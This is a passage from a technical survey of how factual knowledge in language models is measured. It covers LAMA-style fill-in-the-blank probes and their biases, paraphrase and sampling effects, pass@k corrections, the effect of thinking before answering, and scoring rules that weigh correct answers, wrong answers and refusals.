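The continent relation shows why that assumption is risky. It covers 975 places, and 705 of them are in Antarctica, because Wikidata has entries for a great many small Antarctic islands and peninsulas. A template that made the model answer "Antarctica" every time would score 72.3% without using the subject at all. With the handwritten template, "X is located in Y", BERT-base scores 25.4%. Splitting the places into two groups gives a better idea of what each template achieves:

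| Template | 705 places in Antarctica | 270 places elsewhere | All 975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Antarctica" | 100 | 0 | 72.3 |
| Handwritten | 34.0 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 98.0 | 27.8 | 78.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 99.9 | 50.7 | 86.3 |

OptiPrompt did recover some facts, since it got half of the other 270 places right. But a model that had never been trained on text could have achieved most of its 86.3%. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt placed Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. With the handwritten template, BERT-base answered "Wales", which is true, but the answer key had "Europe". The handwritten template's score is therefore too low as a measure of stored knowledge, because the template doesn't make clear that the answer should be a continent.

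Jiang and colleagues had already proposed a correction for some answers being much more common than others. They calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaged the results, so that "Antarctica" would count no more than "Europe". Across all 41 relations, this reduced the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0 to 2.2. The score for BERT-base with handwritten templates fell only from 31.1 to 22.8, so much of what it got right cannot have come from repeating the most common answer.

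To find out how much a template can learn during the search, Zhong and colleagues trained templates for a copy of BERT with its weights replaced by random numbers. This copy had no knowledge, so any right answer had to come from the facts used in the search. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% on the real BERT-base with the same test facts. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random copy, but this does not rule out that its templates also learned answers during the search. On the real model, it found templates for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time, such as "bishop" for the position a person held.

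Templates can also exploit patterns in names. A simple statistical classifier trained only on the additional facts learned that organisations with "football" in their name tend to belong to FIFA, and that the Chevrolet Impala is made by Chevrolet. It got 24.6% of the T-REx facts right.

Zhong and colleagues used these controls to divide the test into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if either the classifier or a BERT model with randomised parts could predict it after training on the additional facts, and hard otherwise.

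| Template | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best paraphrase | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

On the hard facts, OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates shrinks from 17.5 points to 8.7, and AutoPrompt's from 11.1 to 2.4. So the handwritten templates missed some facts that BERT-base had stored, but perhaps half of OptiPrompt's improvement, and most of AutoPrompt's, did not come from recovering those facts. This split is rough, because BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, and some hard ones may follow patterns that the controls missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of such tests, adds that a prompt search can also help legitimately, by finding wording closer to the model's training text.

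Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, raised a similar objection to handwritten templates, which involve no training. They built a second test, WIKI-UNI, that kept the same 41 relations but made every answer equally common within its relation. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in LAMA, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI, where its precision fell from 30.4 to 16.5.

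Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving only "(blank) was born in (blank)". In more than half of the relations, BERT-large's top answers for the second blank correlated above 0.6 with its top answers when the subject was included. They call this guided guessing, meaning that the template determines a range of likely answers and the subject shifts the choice a little.

This also explains why some "better" templates have the wrong meaning. When the fact being tested was where people worked, "X was born in Y" scored 40.3 and "X used to work in Y" only 11.0. The first template happens to steer the model towards cities that are common in the answer key. Across the three kinds of template that Cao and colleagues compared, scores rose as the model's predictions from the template alone, with no subject filled in, came closer to the distribution of answers in the key.

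Still, BERT-large's score of 16.5 on WIKI-UNI is about ten times what a constant answer would get, so the model was using the subject for a fair number of facts. Part of the fall may also be because a balanced test contains more rare answers, which a model is less likely to have learned.

A subject's name can also reveal the answer. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) pointed out that people with Italian-sounding names frequently speak Italian, so a model can guess the language of someone it has never read about. They made a smaller test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by deleting facts whose subject contains the answer and facts about people whose first name or surname BERT itself associates with the answer. If BERT takes "Jean" to be a common French name, for example, a correct answer about the actor Jean Marais doesn't show that it knows anything about him.

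LAMA-UHN's filters removed about a fifth of the T-REx facts. BERT-base's score with handwritten templates fell from 31.1 to 21.8, below the 23.8 from always giving the most common answer. OptiPrompt's score fell from 48.6 to 38.4. LAMA-UHN is probably somewhat too strict, since a model may well know a person's native language even when the person's name suggests it.

### Negations, distractions and paraphrases

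In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) kept LAMA's facts but added "not" to its templates. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For T-REx relations in which many subjects share an object, its first choice was the same with and without "not" in 45% of cases, compared with 89% for a version of ELMo, an older model. Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models largely match subjects with words that often appear near them, regardless of what the sentence asserts.

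A second experiment used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front of each. The model had given Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, but with "Kiev?" in front of the question it answered Kiev. In the same group of relations, BERT-large got 22% of the questions wrong when the added word was chosen at random, and 60% wrong when it was an incorrect answer that the model had already ranked highly. With 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question, it still got 41% wrong.

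The misleading word cannot have removed anything from the weights, so the losses it caused are failures of recall. The negation results cast doubt on the models' correct answers, because a model that gives the same answer to a statement and its opposite may have stored only that two words belong together. Both experiments used small models from 2018 and 2019, so current models may not fail in the same way.

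Paraphrases are a gentler test, because the right answer stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. Consistency is the share of pairs of paraphrases that get the same answer. If a model answers "Paris" to four of five paraphrases and "Lyon" to the fifth, six of the ten pairs agree and its consistency is 60%. Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, with large differences between relations.

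*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes two restrictions in how ParaRel measures consistency. ParaRel uses only relations with a single correct object, because otherwise two different answers could both be right, and the model must choose from the answers that occur in the relation being tested. Consistency also needs to be read together with accuracy, because a model that answers "Antarctica" to every question about location is perfectly consistent but usually wrong.

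### More templates and longer answers

Later tests fixed many of these faults. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, dealt with the dependence on wording by using 100 templates for each of the 41 relations. They wrote five, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and asked human reviewers to check the quality. Their test, MyriadLAMA, builds on LAMA-UHN and accepts more answers, such as "Britain" as well as "UK". It also includes alternative names for the subjects, which brings the total to about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

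They also adapted the test to causal models, which cannot use the text after a blank in the usual way. The prompt tells the model to predict the missing word, and may include four worked examples. Three scores for each model show how much depends on the template:

| Model | Average over templates | Best template for each relation | Any template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (whole-word version) | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
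| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 33.9 | 65.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, four examples | 66.2 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

Without examples, estimates of the share of these facts that Llama 3 8B knows range from 34% to 88%. Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on what the model contains. Lucky guesses probably inflate it a good deal, because the model gets so many attempts. A model that picked one of seven continents at random would have a 95% chance of naming the right one at least once in 20 independent tries. The middle column is also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best template using the test facts themselves.

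With four examples from assorted relations, Llama 3 8B's average rose from 34% to 52%, and the share of its answers that consisted of one word rose from 16% to 81%. Examples from the same relation raised the average to 69%, and using the same template as well raised it to 73%. Much of the initial failure was therefore due to the model not identifying the task. Similarly, Cao and colleagues had found that ten examples raised BERT-large's precision from 30.4 to 36.2, mostly by indicating the type of answer required. Among candidates of the right type, the correct one rose in the ranking about as often as it fell.

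MyriadLAMA still uses mainly one-word answers, which excludes many facts and makes models hard to compare. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, report that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of 194 country names into several tokens. A test of RoBERTa that allowed only single-token answers would have to leave out, on average, 63% of the facts in a LAMA relation.

BEAR avoids the problem by scoring whole statements, so answers can have any number of tokens. For each fact, the software inserts every candidate answer into the template and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. The candidate in the highest-scoring statement counts as the model's answer. In the paper's example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). Wiland and colleagues found that adding the logarithms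 worked better than averaging them, probably because an average favours long words whose last pieces are easy to predict.

BERT is a masked model and does not calculate probabilities from left to right, so the software hides each token in turn, together with any later pieces of the same word, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. The sum is not a true probability of the sentence, but the researchers can still use it to rank the statements in the same way.

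The set of facts also addresses the earlier criticisms. It contains 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. Each fact has one correct answer, and within a relation all answers are equally common. Wiland and colleagues left out subjects whose names reveal the answer, facts likely to change, and obscure subjects unlikely to appear in a model's training data outside Wikipedia. They wrote three templates per relation and report the average. Random guessing scores 4.7%.

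In a comparison of 22 models, masked models scored slightly higher than causal models of similar size. At around 350 million parameters, RoBERTa-large scored 21.5% and BERT-large 19.9%, compared with 19.6% for OPT 350M and 19.0% for GPT-2 medium. The largest causal models scored far higher, with Llama 2 13B reaching 66.9%. Some of the newer models were also less sensitive to wording. When the template for capitals was changed to "has its governmental seat in", BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80%, while the accuracy of the Llama 2 models did not fall.

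This design limits BEAR to measuring recognition, with about 23 candidates in most relations. A BEAR score of 60% is therefore weaker evidence of recall than the same score on a test like SimpleQA.

### What the format is still good for

Developers now test chatbots mostly with questions, but questions are awkward for a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. Such a model has learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. A fill-in-the-blank probe uses this skill. If the software ranks statements, the model does not need to follow instructions or format its answer, it cannot refuse, and nobody has to grade free-text answers. In 2026, Calderon and colleagues still used the format to check whether a model could complete a fact in its original passage.

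The same properties let a developer run one fixed set of statements on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, and track how the score changes. The test also takes little enough compute to be used for comparing training methods, though even there a single template can mislead. Zhao and colleagues compared BERT-large with the whole-word version, whose training differed only in hiding complete words instead of pieces of words. BERT-large scored higher than the whole-word version on LAMA-UHN's single templates but lower across MyriadLAMA's many templates.

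Comparisons before and after post-training are harder to interpret. With four examples, Llama 2 7B scored 66.2% on MyriadLAMA, and its instruction-tuned version scored 59.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tuning erased some factual knowledge, but the tuned model may instead have kept the facts and become worse at this unusual task. Ranking statements would not require the model to follow the prompt, but post-training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary sentences, so this comparison would not settle whether the facts are gone either.

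## Wording, repeated sampling and thinking before answering

Current chatbots accept plain questions, so testers no longer need to search for templates as they did with BERT. A chatbot's score still depends on the wording of the question, the text before it, the number of attempts, and whether the model thinks before answering.

### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put reworded SimpleQA questions to 13 models. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and software discarded any that stayed too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning. The models always chose the most likely next token, so differences between answers came from the wording and not from random sampling. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly:

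| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.6 |

The averages barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common verdict across all wordings of a question, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right and gained 7.2% of the others. The losses and the gains each came to just over 4% of the test questions. A single wording is therefore good enough for comparing models' overall scores, but not for deciding whether a model knows a particular fact.

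Some of the variation has nothing to do with recall. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of paraphrases, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing as the original, so a few paraphrases probably had a different answer. GPT-4o also declined to answer more often when questions were paraphrased, refusing 64% of the paraphrases compared with 56% of the originals.

Faghih and colleagues also told seven models to paraphrase each question before answering it. Six then got more questions right, which the researchers attribute to better retrieval. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined far less often. GPT-4.1 is better evidence for their explanation, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

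Earlier conversation can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, examined 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a user's false correction. When they repeated the question, the model gave the right answer 16 times with the conversation still in the prompt and 42 times when they replaced it with a neutral exchange.

### Worked examples and base models

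A few worked examples before the real question can show a model what form its answer should take, as in MyriadLAMA. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses two examples with brief answers to get replies that are easy to compare.

Sometimes the examples must also show the model what is being asked. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must first use stored facts to work out that the relation is nationality, and then recall that Curie was Polish. The answer "France", where she did her research, would be a true fact about the wrong relation. Another difficulty, noted in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), is that a model may never have seen its facts as bare pairs like these during pretraining.

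Worked examples are especially useful for base models, because they provide a pattern to continue. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) used them in a competition that allowed open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters but no search or fine-tuning. To get the area of Lake Vygozero, Khalil and Mourad gave the base model several sentences stating the areas of other places, followed by an unfinished sentence about Vygozero. The examples ranged from small areas to large ones, so that they would not bias the answer towards one size.

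Khalil and Mourad compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had post-training, on 100 questions about areas. They tried several wordings and drew 8 to 12 answers for each. The model's most common answer counted, and it was right if it came within 5% of the true figure. The table gives the percentage of right answers for each model's best wording, which makes all the scores slightly too high:

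| Model | Base, completing text | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completing text | Base, right at least once | Tuned, right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

The chat format cannot explain the gap, because the tuned models did about as badly when they completed text. Khalil and Mourad call the loss an "instruction tax" and conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts. But post-training may only have made the right answers less probable. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from 12 samples 78% of the time.

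The size of the loss also varies widely. The eight-point gaps for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, although the base version did at least as well in every comparison on areas and seating capacities. On the full competition test, which covered six kinds of fact, using the tuned weights instead of the base weights lowered scores by 8.5 points for both Gemma 3 models and 1.6 points for Mistral Nemo, but did not lower Gemma 2's score. The loss seems to be largest for precise numbers. Khalil and Mourad's best chat system for Gemma 3 27B trailed the base model by 20 points on areas but by only one point on which countries share a border.

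### Counting several attempts

Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Raising a setting called temperature makes the choice more random, giving unlikely tokens a better chance. Many researchers therefore draw several answers and report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether models could write working programs, and other researchers have since applied it to factual questions.

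If each sample has a probability *p* of being right, then pass@*k* for that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Testers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *r* that are right. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@*k* as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average the results over all questions. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no right answer.

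Replacing *p* in the first formula with the observed share *r*/*n* gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a tester draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The tester gets no right answers with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5, and two with probability 0.25. Using *r*/*n* gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.625. The estimator that Chen and colleagues use gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

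Even an unbiased estimate depends on the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one.

A more serious problem for measuring knowledge is that pass@*k* rewards guessing. The table shows how often a model that knows nothing about a fact would get at least one hit by guessing among equally likely answers:

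| Possible answers | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.3% | 58% | 99.98% |
| 50 years | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 names | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

With 100 tries, a model that guessed at random would appear to know the month of almost every event. Partial knowledge has a similar effect. If a model knows only the half-century in which something happened, it has 50 years to choose from instead of 500, and its chance of guessing the right year at least once rises from 18% to 87%.

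Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, observed lucky hits from repeated sampling in a mathematics test with only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 tries per question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got every question right at least once. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k*, the number of tries, between 2 and 32 to limit this effect. But if the answer is a month, 32 random guesses would still include the right one 94% of the time, so no single limit suits every type of question.

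Coverage, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in repeated tries, needs to be corrected for lucky guesses. Suppose a model covers 40% of a set of questions about years in 100 tries per question, and luck alone would give it a right answer to 18% of the questions it doesn't know. If *K* is the share it knows, then 0.40 = *K* + 0.18 × (1 − *K*), which makes *K* about 27%. Models don't make all guesses with equal probability, so testers could estimate the effect of luck from the model's own output, by grading its answers to one question against the answer key for other questions of the same type.

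Dragoi and colleagues instead propose requiring a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of questions for which at least a fraction τ of the samples are right. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With more tries, A's pass@*k* approaches 100% while B's stays at 50%, so A seems to know far more. At τ = 0.8, however, B scores 50% and A scores zero.

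They also prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ on threshold τ. For pass@100, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%, so the score mostly reflects whether a right answer ever appears. A safety tester may want to know this, but the score is a poor guide to what a user would get from asking a question once.

### Switching thinking on and off

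Thinking lets a model work through a mathematics problem in steps, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question like "Who wrote this book?", which has no steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch thinking off. Each model's weights were the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers had to come from how the model was run.

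The researchers used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. The EntityQuestions items asked who wrote a work, whom a person married, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. They chose these relations because each has many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rare. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

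Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both tests, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. Thinking nearly doubled pass@*k* for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. If thinking only made already fairly likely answers more likely, the model without thinking should have caught up after enough tries. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking gives models access to stored facts that they would otherwise almost never produce.

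Thinking may also make the answers more varied, which would increase the number of lucky guesses. This is a smaller concern for EntityQuestions than for SimpleQA Verified, which includes dates and numbers. The sampling settings may also have contributed to Qwen's large gain. Qwen's answers were sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability with thinking off, and 95% with thinking on. The stricter limit would have removed some rare right answers. But both Gemini models also improved, and at least Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same limit in both modes.

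To summarise each pair of curves, Gekhman and colleagues calculate

Ω = Σ *k* × (onₖ − offₖ)/offₖ ÷ Σ *k*

where onₖ and offₖ are the values of pass@*k* with and without thinking, and *k* runs from 1 to 100. The measure gives more weight to large *k*. It was highest for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker models have more knowledge they cannot reach. But Ω measures relative gains, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Some of the difference between models is therefore due to their starting points.

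The gains do not seem to come from breaking complex questions into steps. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that need several steps or some reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues found no larger gain on these than on the simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not rule out that thinking had no effect on the complex questions. About 90% of the test questions are single-step, so the complex group was small and they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, accuracy also improved on the simple questions, which breaking a question into steps cannot explain.

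Thinking does not always raise the score for a single answer. When Faghih and colleagues turned it on, accuracy on the original SimpleQA questions fell from 4.2% to 3.8% for Qwen3 32B and from 5.0% to 3.2% for the 14B version. The 14B model also declined 60% of the questions with thinking, compared with 25% without it. Of the questions it attempted, it answered 8.0% correctly with thinking and 6.6% without. This comparison is rough because the two runs covered somewhat different questions, but it suggests that thinking can improve recall while making a model more likely to decline.

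Thinking before answering also helps newer models, particularly with harder facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. They also found that thinking mostly recovered facts the models had already encoded.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that thinking gives the model more computation. A model performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more operations to find the fact, whatever the text contains.

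To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text, and had the model answer again. The table compares the resulting accuracy for a single answer with the accuracy in both ordinary modes:

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
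| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers also tested whether thinking mode alone could explain the gain, for example because more of the model's training used that mode. They kept thinking mode on but inserted "Let me think." only once. This produced a lower pass@*k* than the long filler, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA Verified, pass@*k* rose until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and fell beyond 4,000.

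One question asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019, and with thinking it correctly answered 2018. The thinking text contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search. The model also answered 2018 after long filler, but it answered incorrectly after the single sentence. A one-year difference in one case could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

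Filler never matched real thinking on pass@*k*, so the researchers proposed a second explanation, factual priming, in which stating related facts makes the right one easier to recall. A person may similarly remember a name after thinking about people connected with it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from each thinking text. It then removed any statement that gave away the right answer or the answer the tested model had chosen, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed facts already in the question. Giving the remaining list to the tested model with thinking switched off recovered most of the pass@*k* gain from thinking. Filler of the same length helped much less, so the benefit came from the facts and not just from a longer prompt. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking text with the list worked as well as full thinking.

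For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking. When it was allowed to think first, it listed the kings in order. The researchers then gave it that text without the statement identifying the tenth king, and it correctly answered Birendra. With filler text instead, it named the seventh king.

The filtered lists could still mention the right answer in another context, which might serve as a hint, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every fact containing the answer. This version worked less well, but still clearly better than filler.

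Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to facts, but this depends on the measure. In the table, filler alone provided about three-quarters of the single-answer gain on SimpleQA Verified and even more on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the scores for ordinary thinking leave out 25 questions from the first dataset and 39 from the second. Related facts seem to matter more for answers that appear only after many tries.

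A model can also recall false facts while thinking. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each extracted fact, then compared thinking texts whose facts were all correct with those that contained at least one error. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the error-free texts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of the texts with errors. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

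Much of this gap could arise because harder questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared texts written for the same question. Those with invented facts still led to fewer right answers, but the difference was much smaller. Invented facts probably do some harm, though inserting false facts into otherwise sound thinking would give stronger evidence.

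Selecting only thinking texts that contained correct facts and no incorrect ones raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The selection relies on web search, so these higher figures are not closed-book scores.

### Training a model to think about facts

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to think before answering. The model tries many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Most of the problems come from fields such as mathematics and programming. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that this leaves models poorly trained to retrieve the facts they store.

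They first tested whether a cue to "think step-by-step" would help models that already think by default. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without thinking, 60.1% with its usual thinking and 61.2% with thinking and the cue. Olmo 3 7B scored 41.4%, 55.1% and 56.1% under the same three conditions. GPT-5.2, which they tested only with thinking on, rose from 90.8% to 91.5% with the cue.

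The cue added 0.8 points on average across four models and two sets of factual questions. It lowered three of the models' scores on a mathematics test, and Ma and Hewitt take this contrast as evidence that models do not do their best thinking about facts by default. But the contrast doesn't hold for GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, because the cue raised its mathematics score by 1.2 points, more than its gain on TriviaQA.

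They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning, and its score on separate test questions rose to 70.0%. All these scores use a fairly loose measure. GPT-5 mini picks out the answer that the reply states most confidently, and the reply counts as right if that text contains an accepted answer. Under exact match, the reply has to consist of an accepted answer and nothing else, apart from minor differences such as capital letters. The two measures give very different pictures of the training:

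| GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| After training | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| After training, with the cue | 62.1% | 70.6% |

Exact match rose by 27.1 points and the looser measure by only 9.9, so most of the apparent gain came from dropping extra words around answers that were already right. The training rewarded this change by giving a full point for an exact match and half a point for a reply that merely contained the answer. After training, the cue lowered one measure and raised the other.

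The remaining 9.9 points are harder to explain as formatting. Part of the gain may be specific to TriviaQA, since the model could have learned what kinds of answers TriviaQA's questions tend to have, as optimised templates did for BERT. On the looser measure, the trained model gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 0.6 on SimpleQA, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary training on the model's own successful thinking texts raised its TriviaQA score to 63.8%, so reinforcement learning added something beyond practice with good examples.

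The thinking did not become noticeably better after training. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many cases the trained model simply named the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling. In another case, the trained model placed a dam in Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico, which looks more like guessing than recall.

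Ma and Hewitt did not measure pass@*k*, so it is unclear whether the training enabled the model to recall facts it previously could not, or made it more consistent on questions it already answered correctly some of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Such a model would do better on an ordinary benchmark but, given 256 attempts at each question, would find the right answer to fewer questions than before.

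## Scoring correct answers, guesses and refusals

A person or program first judges which of a model's replies are correct. The tester then decides how many points to give wrong answers and refusals. The same replies can put a model first under one scoring rule and second under another.

### Grading the replies

Many short-answer tests use another language model as the grader. The grader for SimpleQA reads the question, the answer key and the reply, then returns one of three labels. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* defines a reply as "correct" if it contains the full answer and does not contradict the key, "incorrect" if any part contradicts the key, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts the key. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "Virgil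 van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect. Adding "I'm not sure" to either reply does not change its grade.

Incomplete answers don't fit these labels well. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two children, "Malia" on its own is graded "incorrect", but a reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is graded "not attempted", even though the model may store the same knowledge in both cases.

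Some testers therefore add a label for answers that are partly right. Artificial Analysis uses "partially correct" for replies that are accurate but not precise enough, such as 25 when the correct answer is 24.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asks models 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. On questions about the work of computer scientists, a model gets half a point if it names the right research field but no paper, system or colleague to support it.

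Automatic graders mostly agree with people on short answers. OpenAI's researchers read 300 of the SimpleQA grader's decisions, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. Li puts the error rate of a Gemini grader at 0.1% to 0.2%, based on a manual audit. Agreement is lower for long answers, where a program must first split the text into separate claims. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), an automatic fact-checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that the program was right in 76, so human grades contain errors too.

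Even a small grading error rate matters when nearly all the answers are right. To check SimpleQA's answer key, OpenAI had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those, more than a quarter, were right. If the grader wrongly rejected the same proportion of right answers from a model that gets 40% of the questions right, this would lower the model's score by only about 0.6 points.

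### Four scores for the same replies

Suppose a model gets *c* of *N* questions right, gets *w* wrong and declines *d*. The four usual scores combine these counts differently. The table applies them to two invented models on a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers everything and gets 500 right. Model B answers 450 questions, gets 430 right and declines the other 550.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
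|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 50% | 43% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 50% | 95.6% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two above) | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*w* + *d*) | 50% | 59.3% |
| Penalty of 0.1 per wrong answer | (*c* − 0.1*w*) / *N* | 45% | 42.8% |
| Penalty of 1 per wrong answer | (*c* − *w*) / *N* | 0% | 41% |

With a penalty of *p*, A scores 500 − 500*p* points and B scores 430 − 20*p*. The scores are equal when *p* is 70/480, or about 0.15, and B scores higher at any larger penalty.

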